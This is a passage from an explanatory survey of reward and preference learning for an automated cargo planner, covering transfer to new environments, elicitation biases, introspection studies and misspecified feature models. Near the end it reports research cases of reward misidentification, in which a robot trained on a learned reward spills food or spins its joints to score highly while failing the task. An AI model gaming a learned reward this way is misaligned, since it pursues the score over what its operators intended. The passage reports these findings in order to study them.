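For operators A and B, the relevant direction is to raise *a* by 1 and *r* by 2 together. This changes no choices in the two-hour region, so the calculation gives zero and the program searches outside that region. Selecting by information gain works the same way, except that the program chooses the circumstances and the expert decides what to do in them.

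Villin and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the expert's in an environment the program has never seen. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

*d*₁ × *d*₂ / *N* + bias

where *N* is the number of demonstrations and *d*₁ is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can reveal the weights. The other factor, *d*₂, grows with *d*₁, and also when the expert's behaviour is erratic compared with what it reveals. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves this part of the error. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the first phase, so a long list costs little later on.

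The bias comes from directions that matter in the new environment but that none of the listed environments can reveal, so it is zero for an environment on the list. Only a more varied list can reduce it, because more demonstrations in the same environments do not reveal the missing directions. If preferred stops add two hours of lateness in every listed region, the program still could not work out what to do in a region where they add three, even after the operator had planned a thousand missions.

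The proof assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that the program has the correct value for how consistently the expert acts. If that value is wrong, the limit rises by an amount that depends on how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on small random tasks with 20 states and five actions. The program could choose from ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert. It then acted in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss compared with the expert, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

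| How the program learned | Ten equally different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments were equally different from each other, using a variety of them brought most of the benefit, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, because going through them in turn wasted demonstrations on the duplicates. A reward function learned from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert, even though the usual reason for learning one is to perform better in new environments.

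The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a second test, with 100 mazes. Choosing the most informative maze from the start performed as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did after 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. However, the proof covers only the version that starts by going through the environments in turn, and that version took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Villin and colleagues think this starting phase is longer than necessary.

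The program often chose mazes with no way to reach a goal. A simulated expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no square it can reach is better than another. A human operator would more likely send an impossible mission back. Giving twenty demonstrations is also a lot of work if each one requires planning a whole mission by hand, so an operator might prefer comparisons set in varied circumstances.

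### Questions chosen for the missions ahead

Comparisons can be aimed at future work if the programmer has examples of it, such as last year's missions in the new region. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that a program does not need to know every weight, only enough to behave correctly where it will be used. Their method scores a question by how well the weights that remain likely after the answer agree with each other about that setting:

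score = the sum, over possible answers *q*, of [the average of *P*(*q* | *w*) × *P*(*q* | *v*) × *f*(*w*, *v*)] / [the average of *P*(*q* | *w*)]

Here *w* and *v* are sets of weights drawn from the posterior, and *P*(*q* | *w*) is the chance that an operator with weights *w* gives answer *q*. The function *f* measures how closely the two sets agree about plans from the new setting. One choice of *f* gives ordinary information gain.

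For example, suppose *a* is equally likely to be 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the operator answers without error. Let *f* be the share of future missions on which two values of *a* favour the same plan. The program is choosing whether to ask if *a* is above 4 or if it is above 6.

| Missions ahead | Score for asking about 4 | Score for asking about 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Only plan X against plan Y, which changes at 4 | 100% | 75% |
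| Missions that change at 4, 6 and 8, equally often | 78% | 83% |

The better question therefore depends on what the planner will do. This method needs only a sample of plans from the new setting, whereas the search for the pair of plans with the largest regret has to solve a planning problem for every possible set of weights.

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three experiments. In each, they asked questions in one setting and tested the result in another.

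| Where the program asked | Where it used the answers | What it had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial options with 15 features | Options in which ten of those features took only values near −1 or 1 | 15 weights |
| A simulated robot arm feeding a patient | A different model of arm | Where the patient wants the spoon |
| Comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health | Comments on a philosophy forum | Weights for writing quality, using features such as readability and relevance |

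The new method did better in all three. The paper reports an improvement of up to 85%, which is a best case rather than a typical gain, without saying which experiment or measure it comes from. The experiments favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers judged success by the same measures of agreement that the program used to choose its questions. All the answers came from simulated users, and about 95% of their choices matched their true priorities. Real people might find questions about the new setting harder than questions about the familiar one, which is a reason to ask about the familiar one.

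Later work also designs the environment for each question. *CRED* searches for an informative environment, for instance by changing grass to gravel on a delivery robot's map. In each environment, it draws several very different sets of weights, finds the best route for each, and scores pairs of routes by information gain. It then shows the person the best pair from the best environment. In the 2025 version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, rewards learned this way gave better results in new test environments than rewards from earlier methods, both in a simple grid world and on street maps.

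This approach needs no examples of future missions, so it suits a planner that might be sent anywhere. On the cargo mission, the program could invent a region where preferred stops add three hours of lateness and ask the operator to choose a route there, which would distinguish A from B. But computing the best route for every set of weights can be slow, and an operator may give less thought to a region that does not exist.

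### Planning with what is still unknown

Often the planner has to act in the new setting before anyone can ask more questions. Most methods then pick one reward function that fits the old answers and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies the pick and that the user gets no warning of how wrong it could be. They propose keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the action whose worst loss is smallest:

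uninformativeness = min over actions *x*, max over reward functions *r* that fit, of loss(*r*, *x*)

When the task is to plan in a new environment, this is minimax regret with the new environment's plans. Lazzati and Metelli add a use for the resulting number, which is to measure how far the old answers fall short for a particular task. The same answers can be sufficient for one mission and not for another. Suppose only operators A and B fit the old answers. If preferred stops add three hours of lateness, making the stops is wrong by one flying hour for one operator and skipping them is wrong by one flying hour for the other, so the uninformativeness is 1. If the stops add four hours, A is indifferent and B is strongly against them. Skipping them is then right for both, so the uninformativeness is 0 and the planner can proceed without knowing which operator's priorities it is following.

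One example uses an imaginary person, Alice, who likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others. The program gets six pieces of evidence: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trips. From these it estimates how much better Alice would find always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the evidence put it anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The program therefore returns 0.20, the middle of the range, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. Picking any one reward function that fits could have given an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence does not settle which policy Alice prefers, and the estimate alone would not show this.

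Even when the priorities are identifiable, errors in estimating the reward function remain a problem. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert observed in one environment, such as a driver on a test track, and a program that must act in another, such as city streets. The simple approach estimates the reward function from the track and fixes it before planning for the streets, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, so the estimate can still adjust during planning.

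Both approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, but they differ in how a small error in fitting the expert's values on the track affects them when data is limited. The error affects the simple approach in direct proportion, while in the joint approach the proportional part cancels and only smaller effects remain. Both approaches are still less accurate when there are too few observations of how each environment works. Tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

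The joint approach does not remove the ambiguity between operators like A and B. Hao and colleagues deal with it by fixing a convention in advance, such as the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The convention picks one reward function out of all those that explain the expert's behaviour equally well. If that function is wrong, both approaches will transfer the wrong priorities to the new environment. The guarantee for the joint approach also requires the expert's data to cover the situations the new plan will run into, which is another overlap requirement.

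### From small problems to larger ones

A system can learn an operator's priorities by asking questions about small planning problems, then apply those priorities to larger ones. A small problem has few valid plans, so the planner can find them quickly and the operator can understand each one as a whole. On a large problem, the planner may need a long time to produce each plan, and nobody can compare two schedules of 40 flights at a glance.

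The weights should carry over if each flight matters separately. An operator who would spend four flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness on one flight would then make the same trade on every flight in a schedule of 40. But small problems can hide distinctions that matter on large ones. With one flight, the total lateness and the worst lateness are the same, so the operator's answers can't show which one they care about. With 20 flights, the two can differ greatly. Twenty flights that are each an hour late have the same total lateness as one flight that is 20 hours late, but few operators would treat them as equal.

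Two flights are enough to test whether an operator cares about the total delay or the worst delay. The program can show one plan in which both flights are an hour late and another in which one is two hours late and the other is on time. An operator who cares only about the total will have no preference, while one who cares about the worst delay will pick the first plan. A small problem should therefore be just large enough to contain every kind of conflict that will arise in the large one, including those between flights, such as two crews needing the same rest base.

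A strict order of priorities carries over to larger tasks less well than weights do, because ties become rare. Suppose each flight is zero, one, two or three hours late, with equal probability. Two plans for a single flight tie on lateness a quarter of the time, so the operator's lower priorities often determine the choice. Two plans for 20 flights tie on total lateness only about 6% of the time. A planner that follows the order learned on single flights will almost always choose by lateness alone, without considering lower priorities such as rest stops.

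The program's estimate of how consistently the operator chooses may not apply to new tasks either. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the logistic model gives a 62% chance that the operator will choose a plan that is better by one flying hour. If the plan is better by one hour on each of 20 flights, the chance rises to 99.995%. A person comparing two crowded schedules is probably less reliable than that, so the program would give too much weight to any answer about large plans.

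The form of the model can also limit it to problems of one size. The scheduler built by Dann and colleagues uses a neural network to score a list of results, such as when the robot finishes each chore. If each chore has its own entry in the list, the network cannot score a day with an extra chore until someone changes and retrains it. Totals, averages and worst cases can describe a problem of any size, but someone has to decide which of them the operator cares about.

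Asking the operator to compare a few schedules for the large problem is a sensible check before relying on weights learned from small problems. To keep each comparison manageable, the program can choose two schedules that differ in only a few flights and list just those flights. If the operator's choices match the predictions, the weights probably also apply to the large problem, at least for changes of that kind.

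### When to ask again

Before each new mission, a program can look for signs that the operator's earlier answers are not enough. Most of these checks take no effort from them.

| Sign | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The weights that fit the old answers disagree about the best plan, and the largest regret is above the tolerance | The plan changes at an *a* of 5, and *a* is between 4 and 10 | A comparison of the competing plans |
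| A feature varies that never varied before | The first mission with both basic and augmented crews | Which crew type the operator prefers, then a comparison |
| A feature is far outside its old range | A 20-hour delay, when earlier questions stopped at two | A comparison that includes a long delay |
| Two features no longer move together | Preferred stops add three hours of lateness instead of two | A comparison in the new conditions |
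| The context or the operator has changed | A relief flight, or a new person on shift | Whether the usual priorities apply |
| The operator keeps rejecting or editing plans | Three rejections in five missions | Whether the plan would work, then what is wrong with it |

A small regret is reassuring only if none of the other signs is present, because a change of context or operator can move the true priorities outside the feasible set without changing the calculated regret.

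Rejections are the main evidence of such a change, but a single rejection is weak evidence. If the program expects the operator to accept nine plans in ten, three or more rejections in five missions would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. After that many rejections, the program should check whether the rejected plans would have worked and, if so, ask the operator new comparison questions.

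It may also help to ask questions during scheduling because, as Dann and colleagues point out, people may not realise what they prefer until then. Their program gathers a few comparisons from the user, makes new schedules with what it has learned, and adds them to the collection it asks about next. It repeats this until the user is satisfied or the questions run out. The user therefore decides when the priorities are good enough, but has judged only the schedules seen so far.

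When the program questions the operator again, it can still use the earlier answers. Suppose its probabilities for an *a* of 1, 3 and 6 are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, and it estimates a 30% chance that the operator's priorities have changed. It can give the old probabilities 70% of the weight and equal probabilities 30%, which produces 0.24, 0.33 and 0.43. The old answers still count, but new ones can overturn them sooner. If the change affects only one feature, the program can keep its estimates for the rest, much as Merker and colleagues keep the weights that a person has demonstrated well and relearn the others. After a new rule on crew duty hours, for example, it could reset *r* and ask about rest stops while keeping its estimate of *a*.

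## When experts' answers misstate their priorities

An operator's honest and careful answer can mislead the program even when the operator's priorities have not changed. Suppose the program infers that an operator would accept six more hours of flying to avoid one hour of lateness, so that *a* is 6. This estimate could be wrong for four reasons, and asking the same question again helps with only one of them.

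| What went wrong | Example | If the program asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The operator misread a column | The answer will probably change |
| Systematic bias | The operator's *a* is 3, but they started from a suggested figure of 10 and came down only to 6 | The answer stays near 6 |
| Limited self-knowledge | The operator says 6, but their choices in real work fit an *a* of 3 | The operator says 6 again |
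| A preference formed while answering | The operator had never considered the trade-off and settled on 6 on the spot | The operator may repeat 6, though a different first question could have led to 3 |

The logistic choice model allows only for random error. If one answer in ten is wrong by chance, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer gives a wrong result less than 3% of the time. With the other three problems, repeating the question only narrows the program's uncertainty around a wrong number.

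### Weights that ignore the range

As noted earlier, the points an operator gives a feature should depend on its range among the plans. Suppose a feature had weight *w*ᵢ when its values spanned a range *R*ᵢ, and the range is now *r*ᵢ. Then

new weight = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of *w*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ/*R*ⱼ) over all features

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people adjust their weights in this way. Their index is 0 for someone who keeps the old weights and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People came closer to full adjustment when the researchers estimated the weights by regression than when people stated them as ratios.

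How experts are asked makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found in two experiments that direct ratings of importance ignored the range, while swing weights and trade-off questions responded to it too little. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's index values as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

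One explanation is that people judge importance against the range of alternatives they consider plausible in general, instead of the ones in front of them, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) concluded in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. An operator who says that lateness matters most may be thinking of all the late flights they have seen in their career.

This can change the recommended plan. For example, an operator's *a* might be 3. On the last mission, the plans differed by up to two hours of lateness and two flying hours. Avoiding the lateness was worth six flying hours to the operator, and saving the flying time was worth two, so they correctly gave lateness 75 points and flying time 25. The next mission offers only plans X and Y from the earlier example. Plan Y arrives two hours later than plan X but saves eight flying hours. Avoiding the lateness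 is still worth six flying hours, so lateness should now get 43 points and flying time 57. The ratio of flying points to lateness points should rise from 0.33 to 1.33, and the index is the share of that rise the operator actually makes.

| Index | Where the value comes from | Points for lateness and flying time | *a* implied by the points | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adjustment | 75, 25 | 12 | X |
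| 0.12 | Direct ratings, Fischer | 69, 31 | 8.8 | X |
| 0.34 | Average, von Nitzsch and Weber | 60, 40 | 5.9 | X |
| 0.62 | Swing weights, Fischer | 51, 49 | 4.2 | X |
| 0.78 | Best result for trade-off questions, Fischer | 47, 53 | 3.6 | Y |
| 1 | Full adjustment | 43, 57 | 3 | Y |

Plan Y is better for this operator by two flying hours, but the program finds it only if the operator makes more than two thirds of the adjustment. Swing weighting gives the operator the ranges explicitly, which helps, but the adjustment still falls just short of that threshold.

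Monat proposes letting people keep their fixed sense of how much each attribute matters and changing the scale to match. The buyer names a price they would consider excellent and one they would consider terrible, and the program scores the real cars between those two, instead of scoring the cheapest car on offer as 10 and the most expensive as 0. Monat tried this with 42 students and staff at an American university, using three cars priced within 200 dollars of each other. With swing weights, 14% of participants got scores that put the cheapest car above one that cost 100 dollars more but had slightly better fuel economy and style, while with the wider scales nobody did. In a second experiment, with televisions, the figures were 23% and 0%. In a third, with guitars, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

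These results are weaker than they look, because Monat judged the methods by whether they picked the product that ought to win, and a person could reasonably prefer to save 100 dollars. The wider scales also depend on numbers that people choose fairly freely. The prices participants considered terrible for a family car ranged from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars. If two buyers both consider 18,000 excellent and give price the same weight, 100 dollars counts about ten times as much for the buyer whose terrible price is 22,000 as for the one whose terrible price is 60,000. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than those based on other ranges.

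A simpler check is for the planner to convert the points back into a trade-off and ask whether the operator would really accept almost six extra hours of flying to avoid one hour of lateness. The planner could instead show the operator plans X and Y and ask which is better. This operator would pick plan Y, which contradicts the 60 and 40 points and reveals the mistake.

### Weights that are too equal

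People also tend to give features weights that are too similar. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, compared five weighting methods by having 146 university students choose a means of public transport. The bias was stronger when students divided up points, used swing weights, or used SMART, which gives the least important feature a fixed score and rates the others against it. It was weaker with two methods that compare features in pairs. These were the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge how many times more important one feature is than another, and the best-worst method, in which they compare every feature with the most and least important ones. Sorting the features into groups first reduced the bias with all five methods.

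If people start from equal weights and adjust them too little, their answers will depend on how a programmer lists the features. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea and tested it on employees of an electric utility, who weighed the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. Each employee weighted the effects twice, once from a single list and once from a list arranged in groups. The results fitted the model.

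Suppose an operator's true weights are 60% for lateness, 30% for flying time and 10% for rest stops, but the operator states weights halfway between equal weights and the true ones. In the second row, the programmer has split rest stops into beds, meals and quiet.

| Features in the list | Equal weights would give rest stops | The operator gives rest stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness, flying time, rest stops | 33.3% | 21.7% |
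| Lateness, flying time, beds, meals, quiet | 60% | 35% |

Splitting a feature adds 13 percentage points to its weight, although the operator's priorities are the same. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias.

Asking in both ways also makes it possible to correct the bias. If *k* is the share of the distance that the operator moves, then

stated weight = starting weight + *k* × (true weight − starting weight)

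The starting weights differ by 26.7 points and the stated weights by 13.3, so *k* is one half. Putting that into either row gives a true weight of 10%. The correction assumes that the operator moves by the same share each time, and it magnifies random errors. When *k* is one half, a three-point error in the stated weight changes the corrected weight by six points, even if *k* is known.

A program can't take *k* from a study of other people. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warned that averages over a large group do not describe the individuals in it, and that averaging itself pushes weights towards equality. If half a group gives lateness 90% and flying time 10%, and the other half gives the reverse, the average is 50% each. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that people in the group had a strong pull towards equal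 weights. For the same reason, the pooled errors that Huber and colleagues reported for choice, rating and matching may not fit a particular operator.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also showed that weights calculated from a ranking alone can easily become biased when the list of features changes. One common formula gives the lowest of three ranked features 11% of the weight. If the programmer splits that feature into three parts and they all stay at the bottom of the ranking, together they get 29%. The formula creates this bias even though the operator has made no error.

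### Starting points that pull answers towards them

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) tested for it in a standard method for checking whether each extra unit of a feature matters equally to a person. An analyst usually begins by suggesting a level of the feature, and the person then names the level whose value is halfway between those of the worst and best levels.

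The 320 online participants imagined renting a flat for between 700 and 1,500 euros a month. One group saw suggestions of 860 and then 1,020 euros, another saw 1,340 and then 1,180, and afterwards everyone gave their own midpoint. With the range scaled from 0 to 1, the midpoints averaged 0.42 in the low group and 0.49 in the high group, a difference of about 56 euros, or 0.59 standard deviations. For commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

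If an operator's range for lateness ran from 0 to 12 hours, a shift like the one for rent would move the midpoint by 50 minutes. That would matter only when two plans are close, but the usual consistency check would probably miss it because the later answers shift with the first. The questions are also hard. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire, mostly for giving values outside the range or the same midpoint three times.

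They tried three remedies: giving no starting point, suggesting a low one then a high one, and suggesting a high one then a low one. For rent, all three produced averages between those of the low and high groups. The first suggestion may still have influenced answers, since the low-then-high group differed significantly only from the high group, and the high-then-low group only from the low group. For commuting distance, the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Leaving out the starting point is the easiest remedy, since it needs no extra question.

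Trade-off questions, the matching questions described earlier, have a built-in starting point, which is the worst level of the feature being adjusted. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people answer such questions in two directions. When people expressed everything in terms of the most important feature, the most and least important features got higher weights and those in between got lower ones. The pattern reversed when they used the least important feature instead. Fitting one set of weights to both sets of answers reduced the bias.

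This supports asking each matching question in both directions, as in the earlier example of lateness and flying hours, and keeping the whole range between the two answers.

Most of these experiments have no correct answer to compare participants' answers with. Rezaei (2020), however, in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, compared students' estimates with known results and found anchoring in both SMART and swing weighting.

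Questions about real preferences may have no correct answer. Sun and colleagues accept the view that people construct preferences as they answer instead of looking them up. If that is true of an operator, the program needs to check whether the answer is stable, for example by repeating its first question at the end from a different starting point. Suppose the operator said 6 at first and says 3 after a dozen comparisons. If they explain that the comparisons changed their mind, the program can drop the early answers as practice. If the answer shifts with the starting point each time, the program should let *a* be anything from 3 to 6 and choose a plan by minimax regret.

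### Do people know their own priorities?

Better questions would not be enough if people do not know what determines their choices. A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein suggested that the weights people say they give to different factors are usually inaccurate. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's explanations of their behaviour are largely inferences made afterwards.

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, tested this by giving people a rule whose weights were known. In the first of two experiments, nine undergraduates priced 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat, and learned the right price after each one. The prices followed the rule

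price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + a random amount

The students then stated how important each feature was. John and Edwards used the stated weights to price the diamonds again, and the median correlation with prices from the true weights was 0.94. Weights fitted to the students' own price estimates did only slightly better, at 0.97.

Giving every feature the same weight would have scored 0.76, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The average also obscures the fact that three students' stated weights did not match the rule. Their price estimates showed that they had learned it, but all three ranked cut first, although carat counted twice as much. They may not have known how they were weighting the features, or they may have answered from what they believed about real diamonds. In the second experiment, with eight other students, stated weights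 matched the rule very well when two features rose together, but less well when features moved in opposite directions, which also made the rule harder to learn.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied people's own preferences rather than a rule learned in an hour. In three of their five studies, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers fitted weights to the choices and compared these with the reported weights.

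| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important features only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

This is much better than many specialists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

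People could have worked out their weights by remembering their choices rather than through any special insight. The study tested this by showing other participants all of one person's choices and paying them a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something about their weights that observers could not infer from the choices alone. A program that only watches an operator would likewise miss something the operator could tell it.

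Some of the weak agreement between people's reports and their choices in older studies may come from the model researchers used to analyze the choices. Morris and colleagues point out that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the features, but in their own data only 40% of people did. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature. If a researcher fits the wrong model to someone's choices, that person's accurate report will look mistaken.

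The results also depend on how agreement is measured. John and Edwards compared predicted prices, which can agree closely even when the weights differ, while Morris and colleagues compared the weights themselves. Even a high correlation between weights does not guarantee accurate trade-offs. Someone who correctly reports that six of nine features don't matter will score well despite getting the ratios among the other three wrong. A planner needs those ratios, and the correlations for the top three features were lower.

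Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted who would do well. An operator's confidence is therefore not a reliable guide to whether their stated weights are accurate, so a program has to compare those weights with the operator's choices.

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. The exceptions are Jacobi and Hobbs's utility employees and the Air Force pilots in the earlier study of landing safety. Experience could make experts either better or worse at knowing their own priorities. They have made the trade-offs many times and may have had to justify them, but they may also have come to make them without thinking. Participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues also had two advantages that an operator who states weights before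 seeing any plans would lack. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their weights right after making 100 choices.

### Showing operators what their answers imply

People may recognise their priorities more easily than they can state them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from among weights fitted to other people's. So someone who states their weights inaccurately may still have insight into their priorities, because turning a sense of what matters into numbers is a separate task.

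This suggests showing the operator the weights the program has inferred. The results on anchoring are a reason for caution, because an operator who sees "you would spend six flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness" may accept 6 just because the program suggested it. A safer version works as follows:

1. Take the inferred weights and make three or four alternatives that would lead to different plans.
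2. Describe each set by its trade-offs and by the plan it would choose on a familiar mission.
3. Show them in random order, without marking the program's estimate.
4. Ask the operator which set is closest to how they decide, and allow "none of these".

An operator guessing among five sets will pick the program's estimate 20% of the time, so a single match is only moderate evidence. If the operator picks another set, the program should present a comparison for which the two sets imply different answers. No study described here has tested this procedure with working planners.

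### The plan people prefer and the plan that helps them

Even an operator who knows their priorities perfectly can choose the wrong plan if they misjudge how the plans will turn out. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this with Planorama, an online tool in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, each a list of steps to follow. Participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then used one of the two, assigned at random. They made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

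The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people using it answered more accurately and quickly, after allowing for differences in skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures probably understate people's judgment somewhat. Each plan had only about seven users, so chance must have decided which plan was labelled more helpful in some pairs, and that pulls any agreement towards 50%. But chance does not fully explain these figures, because an AI agent's success with the trivia plans identified the more helpful one 63% of the time. In a second test, which did not depend on these labels, people did about equally well whether they got the plan they had preferred or the other one.

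Some of the mistakes had visible causes. People preferred plans with fewer steps, though in maths the number of steps had no clear effect on how much a plan helped. Other problems appeared only when someone carried out the plan. For one trivia question, most people preferred a plan with a single web search to one with two smaller searches. The single search could lead to an irrelevant page, while everyone who used the two smaller searches got the right answer. In a basketball problem, most people chose the familiar method of adding up all the points before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% of those who used it were right at the first attempt, compared with all of those who used the less familiar method.

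The plans came from language models released in 2024, and newer models may write plans with fewer hidden flaws. But people have difficulty judging a plan by reading it, whichever model wrote it. An experienced cargo planner probably has less difficulty than someone facing a new puzzle, because the planner has seen how hundreds of similar plans turned out. Cargo planning also involves conflicts between goals, while every Planorama question had a right answer that everyone wanted to reach quickly.

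### Following the choice or the outcome

An operator's choice depends on both a value (how much lateness matters) and a forecast (how late each plan will be). Records of past flights can correct the forecast but not the value. Suppose an operator always sends aircraft through base P instead of base Q, even though the planned flights are otherwise identical. A program that learns only from these choices would conclude that the operator likes base P for its own sake. But the operator may choose it because they believe crews there refuel aircraft faster, when the flights logged through base P actually arrive 90 minutes later on average.

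The program can tell the two apart by asking, "If the route through P arrived 90 minutes later, would you still choose it?" If the operator says yes, perhaps because crews sleep better there, the choice reflects a value and the planner should follow it. If the operator says no, the planner should correct only its forecast for base P, as it did with the closed refuelling stop.

The planner should give outcomes more weight than choices when the operator has named the outcome as the goal, someone can measure it, and there are enough comparable records. Lateness usually meets these conditions, but crew comfort may not, and a planner that optimised only what it could measure would neglect comfort. Balepur and colleagues also warn that considering only what helps people, and not what they like, risks being paternalistic. The operator is responsible for the mission and may know something that isn't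 in the log, for example that base P hired more ground staff last week. The planner should therefore show the evidence and let the operator decide, instead of quietly switching the route.

The evidence also has to be strong enough to be worth showing. If arrival times typically vary by about two hours from flight to flight, seven flights through each base can't establish a 90-minute difference, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 30 flights through each base, chance would do so less than 1% of the time. Even then, the planner should check whether worse weather on the flights through base P explains the difference.

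## When the model of the expert is wrong

The program can learn the wrong priorities even when the operator answers every question accurately, because it interprets the answers using assumptions that may be wrong. These include which features matter, what formula combines them, how people make mistakes, and which plans the operator was choosing from. If any of these assumptions is wrong, more answers of the same kind can make the program more confident in a false conclusion.

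### A feature nobody listed

Suppose an operator would accept four extra flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness, so *a* is 4. The operator would also accept five extra flying hours to avoid airfield K, which is congested. The program's features include flying hours and lateness but not congestion.

| Mission | Route | Flying hours | Hours late | Stops at K | Utility to the operator | Program's estimate if *a* = 1 |
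|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Short | 42 | 1 | No | −46 | −43 |
| Past | Long | 44 | 0 | Yes | −49 | −44 |
| New | Short | 40 | 2 | Yes | −53 | −42 |
| New | Long | 45 | 0 | No | −45 | −45 |

On past missions the operator always took the short route, because the long one stopped at K. The program treats these choices as accepting an hour of lateness to save two flying hours, so it infers that *a* is less than 2. On the new mission, the short route stops at K. It still scores better for every *a* below 2, so the program picks it and reports a largest regret of zero, although the operator's actual regret is eight flying hours.

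Because the feature was missing, the program misjudged *a* on the old missions and then left out the cost of K on the new one. With the correct *a* of 4, it would have picked the long route even without accounting for K.

Even with K on the list, the program does not know how much the operator dislikes it. If avoiding K is worth *c* flying hours, the past choices show only that *a* is less than *c* + 2. This is true of the real operator, but also of one whose *a* and *c* are both 1, who would want the short route on the new mission. The program would at least find that the two operators would choose different routes, and could ask a question.

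*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A program learned a reward function from comparisons of the robot's movements, and the robot was then trained to maximise it. When the reward function included information about the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. The program needed the information to learn the priorities, but the robot didn't need it to do the task. A robot trained on the true reward function succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

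Listing every feature anyone can think of causes a different problem. In another test, a robot arm had to move its tip to a target, and the list included joint speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. After more than 52,000 comparisons, the learned reward function predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly. But the arm trained on it folded up and spun, and reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. In the training data, higher speed was correlated with slightly better results. Spinning took the arm to speeds far outside that data, where this slight correlation produced a very high score. A planner runs the same risk whenever it searches for the highest-scoring plan. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a related problem in more recent models, which rely too much on unstable features, and detects this from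 patterns in their internal activity.

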